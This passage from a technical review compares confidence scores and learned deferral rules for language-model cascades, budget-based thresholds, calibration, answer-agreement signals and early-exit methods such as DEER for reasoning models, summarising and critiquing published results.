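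### No simple score won everywhere

These are some of Gupta and colleagues' results, as percentage changes in area relative to random escalation. Length is the average number of tokens in the reference answers. The last column gives results for a learned deferral rule that combines several of the scores.

| Task | Length | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Quantile 0.8 | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
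| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 1.0 | +2.6 | +2.6 | +2.6 | +2.6 | +2.8 |
| MNLI (sentence relations) | 1.9 | −2.6 | −0.3 | −2.0 | +7.3 | +10.4 |
| TriviaQA | 4.0 | −13.1 | +3.6 | −13.1 | +2.4 | +15.5 |
| Swahili question answering | 12.2 | +9.7 | −5.2 | +7.1 | −9.7 | +5.2 |
| German–French translation | 33.6 | 0.0 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| French–English translation | 35.3 | +2.8 | −1.0 | +2.8 | +2.2 | +3.0 |

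On BoolQ every simple score gives the same result because the answer is a single token. With longer answers the choice of score matters a lot, and one that works on one dataset can do worse than chance on another. The sum does best on Swahili questions but worse than chance on TriviaQA. The mean works on TriviaQA but does worse than chance on Swahili.

Across the 17 tasks, the sum beat the mean on nine, lost on four and tied on four. The mean ranked first only in ties, on the two tasks with one-token answers. The sum and the minimum each did worse than random on two tasks, the mean on three, the 0.8 quantile on four and the 0.4 quantile on five.

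Some of these gaps are based on little data. The Swahili test had only 499 questions, so the accuracy gap of 2.3 percentage points between the sum and the mean amounts to about 11 questions. TriviaQA had 10,000 test questions, and the corresponding gap of 1.4 points amounts to about 140.

Gupta and colleagues measured how well each score predicted whether Large would do better than Base on a TriviaQA question. The sum had an AUROC of 0.31, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Reversing the rule, so that it escalated the answers with the *highest* sums, would have given 0.69, about the same as the learned rule's 0.68.

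One explanation is that the larger model may be no better on the cases where the smaller one is least confident, a problem Jitkrittum and colleagues had described. With accuracies this low, when Base failed on a question, Large usually failed too, so escalating it wasted money. A later experiment fits this explanation. When *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* used Llama 3.1-70B as the larger model, the sum beat random escalation on TriviaQA with all ten smaller models.

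But shared ignorance can't be the only cause, because the mean had an AUROC of 0.53 on the same answers. The sum and the mean differ only in whether they are divided by length, so length must also have mattered. Large probably improved least on Base where Base gave a long answer. The reverse seems to have been true on the Swahili questions, since both scores that tend to escalate long outputs did well there.

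MNLI needs a different explanation. The model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so it has only three labels to choose from. The label lengths have a mean of 1.9 tokens and a standard deviation of 1.4, which is about what two one-token labels and one four-token label would give. Once the model has produced the first token of the long label, the rest are almost certain. A cascade using the 0.8 quantile would then treat the long label as safe however unsure the model was of its first token, and escalate only the short ones.

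If this is right, the 0.8 quantile did well on MNLI largely because it revealed which label Base had chosen. That would be useful if Base were wrong much more often when it gave some labels than others, but it has little to do with doubt about a particular answer. A rule based on it would also be fragile, because renaming the labels could remove the effect.

### Learning the rule from examples

Since no single score worked everywhere, Gupta and colleagues trained a small neural network for each task to combine them. Its input was 22 numbers: the sum, the mean and 20 quantiles, about half of them between 0 and 0.1, where the least probable tokens are. An advantage of quantiles is that their number stays the same whatever the output's length. Giving the network the raw token probabilities in order, with zeros filling the unused positions, worked poorly on many tasks, presumably because the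 tenth token in one answer is unrelated to the tenth in another.

The training target was 1 if Large was right and Base was wrong, and 0 otherwise. For translation, it was the difference between the two models' BLEURT scores. The network therefore learned to predict when escalation would help, not just when Base was wrong. The 0-or-1 target loses some information because it gives the same value to a question that both models get wrong and one that only Base gets right. Escalating either wastes money, but escalating the second also replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. Jitkrittum and colleagues used a target of −1 for the second case in their work on image classifiers.

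The learned rule gained 15.5% over random escalation on TriviaQA and 10.4% on MNLI, far more than any simple score. It also did best on all three translation tasks, by smaller margins. Across all 17 tasks, it beat every simple score on seven, tied with the best one on three, and lost to at least one simple score on the other seven.

Some of the learned rule's losses were minimal, as Gupta and colleagues describe them, but others were larger. On Swahili questions the rule gained 5.2% and the sum gained 9.7%, and on Indonesian questions the gains were 2.2% and 7.4%. Four of the seven losses came on the four tasks with the fewest training examples, between about 3,600 and 4,900 where most tasks had about 10,000, so a shortage of data may explain much of the problem. A team with only a few hundred labelled cases would have good reason to start with a simple score.

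They also tried adding embeddings, the vectors of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. One version added Base's final embeddings, averaged over the tokens of its answer. Another also used the embedding of the first token from an early layer of Large. The table gives the gains over random escalation:

| Task | Scores only | With embeddings from both models |
|---|---|---|
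| ANLI, first round (sentence relations) | +6.6 | +12.5 |
| MNLI | +10.4 | +12.2 |
| TriviaQA | +15.5 | +19.6 |
| French–English translation | +3.0 | +2.9 |
| Lambada (predicting a missing word) | +3.1 | +1.8 |

The embeddings helped most on classification, plausibly because the first token of a classification answer often determines the whole answer, while the difficult word in a translation may come much later.

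Base's embeddings need no extra model call, and they account for much of the benefit. On MNLI, the AUROC for predicting useful escalation rose from 0.86 to 0.92 with Base's embeddings and to 0.95 with Large's as well. Large's embedding takes more computation than it might seem, because FLAN-T5's encoder must read the whole prompt before even the first layer of the decoder, which writes the answer, can run. The area under the deferral curve leaves out this computation because it counts only the share of cases escalated.

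### A later test in which the mean won

Wang, Augenstein and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion about the simple scores in *Cascade-Aware Training of Language Models*. Their main aim was to train a small model for its place in a cascade. They fine-tuned Gecko, the small version of Google's PaLM 2, with a loss that ignored any token that neither Gecko nor the larger Otter predicted correctly. This was meant to keep Gecko from using its limited capacity on material too hard even for Otter. The training raised the cascade's accuracy on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, by about 2 percentage points when roughly 20% of queries could go to Otter.

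The cascade used the mean to decide what to escalate. To test this choice, Wang, Augenstein and colleagues replaced the mean with the sum, the minimum, the maximum, the 0.4 quantile and the 0.8 quantile. The mean did best on SuperGLUE and a set of six translation tasks, under two versions of the new training loss. The 0.4 quantile came close. They published the comparison only as curves, so the exact size of the mean's advantage is unclear.

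The minimum was also generally worse than the mean in the paper's comparison on a Gecko that had received ordinary fine-tuning. The special training may have contributed to the mean's advantage, since it could change how Gecko's confidence relates to its accuracy, but at least part of that advantage was present without the new loss.

Gupta and colleagues drew a separate curve for each task, while Wang, Augenstein and colleagues pooled the tasks within each collection and applied one threshold to all of them. Pooling can make the sum perform badly because the sum penalizes long answers. For example, a one-token label at probability 0.5 has a sum of −0.69, and a 30-token answer in which every token has probability 0.97 has a sum of −0.91. The sum therefore escalates the long answer first, even though the label may be right only half the time. Their means are −0.69 and −0.03, so the mean sensibly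 escalates the label first. SuperGLUE and the translation tasks were in separate pools, so the differences in length within each pool were probably smaller than in this example.

In the function-calling tests by Ye and colleagues, however, the sum ranked answers better than the mean on a mixture of tasks, so pooling tasks doesn't always favour the mean.

Fine-tuning may also matter. FLAN-T5 Base had only a few examples in its prompt, and some of its translations were badly broken. A model trained for thousands of steps on the same kind of task should produce fewer loops and stray symbols, leaving fewer errors for the minimum to detect. The metric also differed, since Wang, Augenstein and colleagues scored translations with BLEU, which counts overlapping words and phrases, instead of BLEURT.

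Neither paper changed these factors one at a time, so the reason for the reversal remains uncertain. The most informative test would be to rerun the original FLAN-T5 cascade with one threshold for all 17 tasks. If the mean then performed best, pooling alone could explain its success.

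## Cascade experiments with newer models

With newer models, the mean does better on translation than it did in the first experiments, but it still does worse than the sum on some tasks. *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* compared the simple scores on ten small models, most of them from the Llama and Qwen families, that escalated to Llama 3.1-70B. The mean had a larger area under the deferral curve than the sum in 29 of 30 comparisons on three translation tasks, and in eight of nine on news summaries. On TriviaQA, the sum had the larger area with all ten models, though narrowly (0.774 against 0.771 with Llama 3.1-8B).

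FLAN-T5 Large, one of the ten, did better on French–English translation with the mean than with the sum (0.727 against 0.722, with 0.717 for random escalation). Gupta and colleagues had found the reverse with a smaller FLAN-T5 model, so the model family is unlikely to explain the difference. This time the prompts contained no solved examples, and the larger model was far stronger. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, FLAN-T5 Large did worse than random escalation with the mean (0.690 against 0.712) and much better with the sum (0.760).

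### Eight models and nine scores

Bouchard ran the largest comparison of the mean with the minimum. He used eight models, from Llama 3.1-8B to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and five benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), TriviaQA, MATH (competition problems), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming).

He randomly split each benchmark in half 50 times. On the first half, he tried every pair of models with every possible threshold, at 500 budgets between the cost of the cheapest model and that of the most accurate one. For each budget, he chose the most accurate pair and threshold within it, then tested them on the second half. The baseline was the best single model within the same budget.

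Five of the nine scores come directly from token probabilities:

- Length-normalised probability ranks answers as the mean log-probability does.
- Minimum token probability ranks them as the minimum log-probability does.
- Probability margin is the average gap between the two most probable tokens at each position.
- Mean negentropy measures how concentrated the probabilities are at each position. It takes the most probable tokens (15, or 5 for the Llama models), rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and computes the entropy. It then divides by the largest possible entropy and subtracts the result from 1, so that 1 means certainty, and averages over positions.
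- Minimum negentropy is the lowest of those values instead of their average.

The other four are learned. Two predict whether the current model is right, one from the five scores above and one from embeddings of the prompt and answer. The other two use the same two sets of inputs, one each, to predict the benefit of escalating, defined as the next model's correctness minus the current model's.

These are the average gains of two-model cascades over the best affordable single model, in percentage points of accuracy:

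| Benchmark | Mean | Minimum | Mean negentropy | Five scores, trained on correctness | Five scores, trained on benefit | Embeddings, trained on correctness | Embeddings, trained on benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.88 | 3.50 | 3.93 | 3.90 | 3.89 | 2.33 | 2.30 |
| TriviaQA | 6.00 | 6.50 | 5.72 | 6.61 | 6.62 | 5.27 | 7.20 |
| MATH | 2.80 | 2.33 | 2.80 | 2.44 | 3.02 | 2.13 | 3.46 |
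| SimpleQA | 7.73 | 7.08 | 8.22 | 7.45 | 7.79 | 6.18 | 7.60 |
| LiveCodeBench | 6.60 | 5.79 | 7.01 | 5.98 | 6.48 | 4.65 | 7.32 |

The mean beat the minimum on four benchmarks, by 0.4 to 0.8 points, and lost by 0.5 points on TriviaQA. The minimum's bias against long outputs could explain its weakness on mathematics and code, but not on SimpleQA, where answers are short. Bouchard gives no margin of error for the differences between scores, so a gap as small as the one on MMLU may not appear on other questions.

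Training the embedding scores to predict benefit instead of correctness raised their gain from 4.65 to 7.32 points on LiveCodeBench and from 2.13 to 3.46 on MATH. The benefit-trained version had the highest gain of all nine scores on three benchmarks, but the lowest on MMLU. It also needs a separate predictor for every pair of models. Combining the five token-probability scores added at most 0.62 points to the gain from the mean alone.

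### How much of the gain comes from the score

A cascade can beat the best affordable single model even if its confidence score is useless. If the two Llama models on TriviaQA were the only ones available, at $4.40 and $40.20 per million questions, a budget of $20 per million would not cover the large model for every question. It would cover the small model for all of them and the large one for 38.8% chosen at random, which raises accuracy from the small model's 57.9% to about 67.6%. Part of the gain in the table therefore comes from spending money that a single model would leave unspent.

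The gain over random escalation is a better test of the score, and Bouchard's identity splits this gain into one term for each model. The identity follows from how often each question is escalated. If questions are ranked from 0 (least confident) to 1 (most confident), the score sends a question at rank r to the larger model a fraction 1 − r of the time, averaged over all escalation rates. Random escalation sends every question half the time, a difference of ½ − r.

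Escalating a question affects accuracy only if exactly one of the models gets it right. A useful score ranks the questions that escalation would fix low and those it would break high. Suppose escalation would fix 20% of questions, with an average rank of 0.35, and break 5%, with an average rank of 0.60. The average gain is then 0.20 × (0.50 − 0.35) + 0.05 × (0.60 − 0.50), or 3.5 percentage points. This gain is related to AUROC because correct answers rank higher than wrong ones by AUROC − ½ on average, for either model's answers.

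Bouchard measured both AUROCs for the two-model cascades that his search had selected. "First" is how well the score predicts the first model's correctness, "later" how well it predicts the later model's, and "gain" is the average gain over random escalation in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Mean: first | Mean: later | Mean: gain | Minimum: first | Minimum: later | Minimum: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
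| MMLU | 0.786 | 0.665 | 2.4 | 0.776 | 0.674 | 2.3 |
| TriviaQA | 0.747 | 0.637 | 2.8 | 0.764 | 0.640 | 3.1 |
| MATH | 0.645 | 0.635 | 0.3 | 0.685 | 0.676 | 0.3 |
| SimpleQA | 0.709 | 0.591 | 0.8 | 0.718 | 0.616 | 0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.756 | 0.666 | 1.7 | 0.735 | 0.664 | 1.1 |

On SimpleQA, the minimum predicts the first model's errors slightly better than the mean does, yet it has almost no advantage over random escalation, because it also predicts the later model's errors better. On MATH its lead in predicting the first model's errors is larger and brings nothing. An engineer who picked the score with the highest AUROC would choose the minimum on both. (The search could pick different models for each score, so the two halves of the table don't always describe the same pair.)

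SimpleQA also had the largest gain over single models, 7.73 points with the mean. The gain over random escalation was only 0.8 points, so most of that improvement probably comes from simply mixing two models.

### Scores that track shared difficulty

Across all benchmarks, the seven scores that estimate correctness had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.80 on the first model's answers. To find out how much a better signal would help, Bouchard simulated scores with an AUROC of 0.9 by adding random noise to each model's record of right and wrong answers. He then mixed in the share of the other seven models that had failed the question and readjusted the scores to keep their AUROC at 0.9.

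The next table shows how the results changed as the scores went from reflecting only the model's own correctness to reflecting as much shared difficulty as the 0.9 target allowed. Gains are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | AUROC for later answer | Gain over random escalation | Gain from allowing a third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.68 → 0.89 | 4.5 → 1.4 | +0.81 → −0.15 |
| TriviaQA | 0.71 → 0.91 | 5.7 → 2.0 | +1.07 → −0.04 |
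| MATH | 0.67 → 0.93 | 3.9 → −1.1 | +0.44 → −0.05 |
| SimpleQA | 0.59 → 0.79 | 3.2 → −1.8 | +0.57 → −0.08 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.64 → 0.89 | 5.3 → −0.1 | −0.07 → −0.03 |

On three benchmarks, escalating by a score that separated the first model's right and wrong answers very well did worse than escalating at random. The escalated questions were the hardest ones, which the later models also got wrong. Computing these scores requires the answer key, so no real system could use them.

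With real scores, cascades of more than two models rarely improved results. Bouchard tested limits of three, four and five models with nine scores on five benchmarks, and compared each of the 135 combinations with a two-model cascade. In 118 comparisons, the higher limit brought no improvement on the test questions, and the largest gain was 0.43 points.

Overfitting is part of the reason. A search over more models always does at least as well on the questions used to choose the cascade, and when three-model sequences were allowed on TriviaQA, the search picked one at 89% of budgets. But the possible gain was also small. Even when Bouchard chose and tested cascades on the same questions, a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget.

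The cost of running the first model may be a bigger obstacle. In another version of the paper, Bouchard reports that a lightweight router, which picks a model before any has answered, beat the best cascade on four of the five datasets. Routing avoids the cost of running the small model on questions that then go to a larger one.

Llama 3.1-8B was the cheapest model on every benchmark, but it was never the first model in the pair that did best at the most budgets. On MMLU and LiveCodeBench, that pair was GPT-4o mini followed by GPT-oss-20B. GPT-oss-20B costs less per token than GPT-4o mini but more per question, presumably because it writes much longer answers.

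### Choosing a threshold from labelled cases and a budget

For a given pair of models, the budget nearly determines the threshold. In the $20 example, the budget covers escalating 38.8% of questions. The engineer can set the threshold without labeled data by running the small model on 1,000 typical questions, sorting the scores and choosing a value just above the 388th lowest.

The engineer needs labels to decide whether escalating that many questions is worthwhile and which pair of models to use. As before, this depends on the cases close to the threshold, now on how much accuracy escalating them gains per extra dollar. If they gain nothing, the engineer should lower the threshold and leave some of the budget unspent. Bouchard proved that in a longer cascade, the best thresholds all have the same gain per dollar, except those set to always or never escalate. If one threshold offered more,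 shifting money to it would raise accuracy at no extra cost. A search based on this condition came within 0.12 percentage points of trying every combination.

A cascade that meets its budget on the labelled cases may exceed it on new ones. Bouchard's two-model cascades using mean negentropy exceeded their budget on the test half 26% to 50% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The average overrun was small, at 1.3% to 5.1% of the budget, counting no overrun as zero. On TriviaQA, however, the overrun was more than 17% one time in ten. A team with a hard spending limit should therefore set its budget below that limit.

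A team can also start from a quality target instead of a budget. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* did this by allowing a loss of 0.02 in kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance.

*Conformal Cascade* (2026) uses labelled cases and a tolerated error rate, α, to build a prediction set for each new question. This is a set of candidate answers meant to include the right one with probability at least 1 − α. If the set contains a single answer, the system accepts it. Otherwise it escalates. The paper proves that, with K models, the accepting model's set includes the right answer with probability at least 1 − Kα in the worst case. With three models and α = 0.05, that guarantees only 85%, or 95% under an additional condition. As with any threshold set on labelled data, these guarantees hold only if new questions resemble the labelled cases.

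### Turning raw confidence into a probability

A threshold is easier to set if the score is a real probability of being right. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling*, converted raw confidence into such a probability with about 300 labelled examples per task. The raw confidence was the probability of a single token. On multiple-choice questions, they used the highest probability among the answer letters. On other tasks, they made an extra call to ask the model whether its answer was true and used the probability of "Y".

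The usual tool for the conversion is logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve from the score to the chance of being correct. It works badly on raw probabilities because most of them crowd together just below 1. Zellinger and Thomson therefore first applied the transformation

ξ = ln(1 / (1 − p))

which stretches the crowded end of the scale. Going from p = 0.98 to 0.99 raises ξ from 3.91 to 4.61, while going from 0.50 to 0.51 raises it by only 0.02. For the "Y" probabilities they used a similar formula that also stretches the scale near 0.

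The transformation reduced expected calibration error by an average of 28.2% across six benchmarks, compared with logistic regression on the raw values. The average reduction ranged from 12.7% on grade-school mathematics to 45.0% on TriviaQA. For GPT-4o mini on MMLU, the error fell from 14.8% to 4.7%.

On multiple-choice questions, this recalibration preserves the ranking of answers by confidence, so it can't improve the deferral curve of a two-model cascade. But it lets engineers predict error rates. In Zellinger and Thomson's tests, rejecting every answer with calibrated confidence below 1 − q kept the error rate among the remaining answers to roughly q or less.

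Recalibration can't separate tied scores either. GPT-4o mini returned a confidence of exactly 1 or 0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions and 76.2% of TriviaQA questions, whereas Llama 3.1-405B did so on 0.1% of each. If nearly half the answers share the top score, a threshold must escalate all of them or none. Escalating any share between about 54% and 100% would then require choosing among the tied answers at random.

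The paper also fits a statistical model of how successive models' confidences vary together, so that a standard optimiser can set all the thresholds at once. For cascades of three or more models, this method reduced the area under the curve of error against cost by 1.9% on average compared with a grid search. Bouchard's results suggest that few teams need cascades this long.

### Agreement between answers

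Checking whether several answers agree takes more compute than reading token probabilities, but it can predict errors much better. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, compared the two on 250 grade-school math problems from GSM8K, using Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. They drew ten answers from the small model, grouped those with the same meaning and computed the entropy of the group sizes. This entropy predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871, against 0.647 for the mean log-probability. The number of calculation steps in the reference solution predicted errors about as well as the mean log-probability, with an AUROC of 0.649.

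Agreement's advantage over the mean log-probability is smaller in a cascade than these figures suggest, because agreement also predicted the large model's correctness (AUROC 0.639), while the mean log-probability did not (0.490). The small model was right on 37.2% of problems and the large one on 48.4%. Putting all these figures into Bouchard's identity gives an average gain over random escalation of 5.2 percentage points for agreement and 3.7 for the mean log-probability.

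Both accuracies are oddly low compared with the 79% that a 3-billion-parameter Llama got on the same benchmark in Zellinger and Thomson's tests. Pishehvar and colleagues limited answers to 256 tokens, which may have cut many of them off, so the result of the comparison might change with complete answers.

Generating the ten small-model answers also took more compute than the cascade saved. Counting a small-model answer as 1 unit and a large-model answer as 12, in line with their sizes, escalating 56% of problems used 10 + 0.56 × 12, or 16.7 units per problem, compared with 12 for sending everything to the large model. In general, k samples and an escalation rate r save compute only if the large model uses more than k / (1 − r) times as much per answer as the small one. Five samples worked nearly as well as ten, and some settings with five matched or beat the large model's accuracy using 9.8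 to 11.6 units. With three samples, the mean log-probability was slightly better than agreement at predicting which escalations would help (0.658 against 0.630).

In *Training-Free Semantic Deferrals for Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith instead proposed comparing answers from different small models. They published fuller results in *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*. In most of their tests, three small models each wrote one answer, and the system compared each answer with the other two using a similarity measure such as BLEURT or word overlap. It kept the answer most similar to the others, but escalated to Llama 3.1-70B if that answer's similarity was below a threshold.

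The table shows the quality of each cascade when limited to 40% of the computation needed to run the 70B model on every input. The token-level column shows results for the best cascade that used a single small model and its token log-probabilities.

| Task | Quality measure | Agreement | Token-level | 70B model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Accuracy | 0.843 | 0.823 | 0.827 |
| News summaries | ROUGE-L (word overlap) | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.267 |
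| French–English translation | BLEURT | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.747 |
| TriviaQA | Accuracy | 0.750 | 0.776 | 0.807 |

Agreement did best on SQuAD, where it beat the 70B model. Its lead was tiny on the two open-ended tasks, and on summaries the lead disappeared when a GPT model did the scoring. Some of the advantage also comes from having three answers to choose from rather than from better decisions about when to escalate.

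A simpler experiment removes that advantage. The system always kept the answer from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and used a 0.5-billion one only to check for agreement. In German–French translation, the area under the deferral curve was 0.631 with agreement, 0.626 with the mean log-probability and 0.613 with random escalation. Agreement also scored highest in the other two translation directions, so even a much weaker second model adds some information about when to escalate.

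On TriviaQA the small models often disagreed because most of them didn't know the answer, so disagreement was a weak signal of which questions to escalate. Judging by parameter counts, the three models also used about 27% of the 70B model's computation before any escalation, which left enough of the compute budget to escalate only about 13% of questions. With the same budget, a single Llama 3.1-8B used about 11% and could escalate about 29%.

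Agreement was also faster in most of the published comparisons. On SQuAD it reached 98% of the 70B model's accuracy with an average delay of 163 milliseconds, against 221 for the token-level cascade and 410 for the 70B model. That token-level cascade used the model with the highest area under the curve, which had 7 billion parameters. A 1.2-billion-parameter model with almost the same area (0.821 against 0.822) took 119 milliseconds with the mean, although the fastest agreement cascade took 87. The agreement figures assume that the small models run in parallel on separate hardware. If they run one after another, their delays add up and can cancel the gain.

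## Stopping once a trial answer looks confident

The kind of score a cascade gives a finished answer can also be used to decide when a single model should stop reasoning. Reasoning models write a long trace before they answer, and much of it comes after the answer has settled. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, drew an answer from five open models after each step of their reasoning. Between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after the model had first reached its final answer.

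Nobody could save all of those tokens, because we can tell which answer was final only in hindsight. A stopping rule can use only the text so far. One option is to have the model give a trial answer partway through its reasoning and look at that answer's token probabilities.

### How DEER works

Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, proposed a method called DEER, which several later papers use as a baseline. It repeats four steps:

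1. The model reasons until it writes a word such as "Wait", which often marks a switch to checking or to a new approach.
2. The software replaces that word with a prompt for a final answer, and the model writes a trial answer.
3. The software takes the highest token probability at each position in the trial answer and averages them.
4. If the average exceeds a threshold, usually 0.95, the software ends the reasoning and the model writes its final answer. Otherwise the software discards the trial answer and the reasoning continues from where it paused.

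In the experiments the model always picked the most probable token, so the highest probability at each position was the probability of the token it wrote. The score covers only the answer, which in mathematics is often a few tokens long, so length affects it less than it affects a mean over a whole response. However, reasoning that has already reached a wrong conclusion can also make the answer's tokens nearly certain.

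On one problem about infinite sums, full reasoning took more than 5,000 tokens. DEER stopped at the first "Wait" and gave the same answer in 1,037 tokens.

Yang and colleagues had first checked how often a model could stop early and still give the right answer. They cut the traces of a 14-billion-parameter model at various points on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems. At least one cut gave the right answer on about 75% of the problems, and a cut in the first half of the trace did so on 36.7%. The model got a few problems right only when its trace was cut early. The best place to cut varied from problem to problem, so a fixed length limit would stop some traces too early and others too late.

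### Which average?

Later papers describe the average in step 3 differently. The formula in the original 2025 paper is an arithmetic mean of the probabilities, and *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes it that way. Min and colleagues call it a geometric mean, which is the exponential of the mean log-probability. According to the notes in the method's code repository, *DEER* (2025), the default is the arithmetic mean, but the version for Alibaba's Qwen3 models uses the geometric mean because those models tended to be overconfident.

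The geometric mean is never higher than the arithmetic mean, so switching to it makes the same threshold stricter. Suppose a ten-token answer has nine tokens at probability 1 and one at 0.55. Its arithmetic mean is 0.955, which passes a threshold of 0.95, but its geometric mean is 0.942, which fails.

The choice of mean matters less in long answers, because both means dilute a single low-probability token. If one token in a 100-token program has probability 0.05 and the rest have probability 1, the arithmetic mean is 0.99 and the geometric mean is 0.97. Yang and colleagues saw this dilution in programming tasks, where trial answers contain long stretches of predictable code. Raising the threshold made the programs more accurate and the reasoning longer. At a threshold of 0.97, the 14B model's output was 62.7% shorter on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, and its accuracy was 4.3 points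 higher. On the harder BigCodeBench, the output was 67.1% shorter and accuracy fell by 0.2 points. They suggest applying the threshold to key tokens instead of the average, which would bring the rule closer to using the minimum token probability.

The Qwen3 version adds a second condition: after the trial answer, the model must itself write the marker that ends its reasoning. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) tested the two conditions separately on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Stopping whenever the model wrote the marker gave higher accuracy than stopping on the confidence score alone. For these models, much of DEER's reliability may therefore come from the marker rather than the averaged probabilities.

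### Accuracy gains that later tests did not repeat

Yang and colleagues reported in 2025 that DEER made reasoning both shorter and more accurate. They tested four sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on MATH-500, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (40 easier competition problems) and GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions). Output was 30% to 43% shorter in words, and average accuracy rose by 1.7 to 5.7 percentage points. The exception was QwQ-32B, whose output was 24% shorter but which made three more errors, partly because it sometimes kept reasoning after the end marker. For the version published at ICLR, Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to 11 models and 10 benchmarks, and reported reasoning 19.1% to 80.1% shorter with accuracy 0.3% to 5.0% higher.

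Three other groups have since compared DEER with full reasoning. The table gives average scores for each model. The token counts from Min and colleagues and from *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2026) include the tokens spent on trial answers. Those from *GLOBE* (Peng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) include only the output that the system kept.

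| Tested by | Model | Full reasoning | DEER | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.0 | 57.9 | −22% |
| Min | Nemotron-Nano-8B | 64.3 | 61.2 | +31% |
| Min | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 81.7 | 81.3 | −22% |
| Hosseini | Qwen3-4B | 78.4 | 77.4 | −25% |
| Hosseini | Qwen3-14B | 83.3 | 79.6 | −38% |
| Hosseini | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.0 | 64.2 | −16% |
| Hosseini | Nemotron-Nano-8B | 73.2 | 72.0 | −16% |
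| Peng | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 82.4 | 81.1 | −27% |
| Peng | Gemma-4-12B | 77.7 | 75.2 | −24% |

DEER scored below full reasoning in all nine tests, usually by one to three points. Some individual losses were larger than the averages. With Qwen3-14B on GPQA-Diamond, accuracy fell from 65.2% to 56.0% while token use fell by more than half.

The original gains were probably due in part to a weak baseline. In the 2025 paper by Yang and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with full reasoning got 26.7% on AIME 2024 and 24.8% on GPQA-Diamond. Min and colleagues got 50.0% and 49.0% from the same model. They sampled at the recommended temperature, while Yang and colleagues always took the most probable token, which can send a model into loops. In one of the 2025 paper's examples, the model reached the right answer in its first reasoning step, then checked it repeatedly and never gave a final answer. Stopping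 early avoids such loops, which adds to the measured gain. Hosseini and colleagues removed this advantage by making the model answer when it reached its token limit, with or without a stopping rule.

Small test sets add to the uncertainty. On AIME 2024, the gain of 6.6 points for the 32B model amounts to two problems.

The savings are also less dependable than they first appeared, because every failed test uses tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, Min and colleagues found that DEER made Nemotron use about four times as many tokens as full reasoning. Hosseini and colleagues found an 18% saving with the same model and benchmark, so token use must depend heavily on details of the set-up. Yang and colleagues measured 43% to 47% lower delays on MATH-500 and AMC, using basic software with no special acceleration. But when Min and colleagues used vLLM, which is much closer to how companies serve models, DEER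 was slower than full reasoning on both models they timed.

On easy tasks, a team should also compare early stopping with turning reasoning off. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, Qwen3.6 got 96.3% with reasoning off, using 189 tokens per problem, and 96.1% with DEER, using 1,240. But on a set of tasks that require an agent to store and retrieve information over a long period, the model scored 34.5% without reasoning and 55.0% with it. DEER matched the full-reasoning score with 28% fewer tokens.

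### Entropy instead of a trial answer

Trial answers use extra tokens and need a prompt that suits the task. Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *Think Just Enough*, instead measured the entropy of the model's ordinary output, computed from the 20 most probable tokens at each position and averaged over all positions. The model first reasoned for up to 8,192 tokens. If the mean entropy was at or below a threshold, the system accepted the answer; otherwise, the model refined it in up to three more rounds of the same length.

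The threshold was the mean entropy of correct first-round answers. Sharma and Chopra say 5 to 10 examples are enough to estimate it. The mean is a cautious choice because roughly half of the correct answers will have higher entropy and go on to further rounds.

With Qwen3-30B on AIME 2024, entropy averaged 0.24 bits for correct answers and 0.45 for wrong ones. On GPQA-Diamond the two groups overlapped more, with averages of 0.40 and 0.56. Llama 3.3 70B showed no reliable difference on GPQA-Diamond (0.242 against 0.255). Sharma and Chopra attribute this to Llama not being trained with the reinforcement learning used for reasoning models. That is plausible, but they tested only one model without that training, and it differs from the others in many other ways.

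The reported savings are 27% to 51% with no loss of accuracy, but the actual savings are probably smaller. Every figure for the two 30-problem AIME sets is a whole number of thirtieths (36.7% is 11 of 30), which suggests that the figures count questions stopped early, not tokens saved. A stopped question still uses the first of its four rounds. If the rounds were equally long, stopping 36.7% of the questions would save about 27.5% of the tokens.

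The accuracy figures are hard to interpret too. The paper reports an accuracy of 88% to 100% on questions below the threshold, but it defines this number in two ways, using either the answers after all four rounds or the answers at which the system would stop. Only the second definition measures whether stopping was safe. The tables also disagree. For the same rule, with GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2024, one shows no loss of accuracy and another shows a loss of 2 points.

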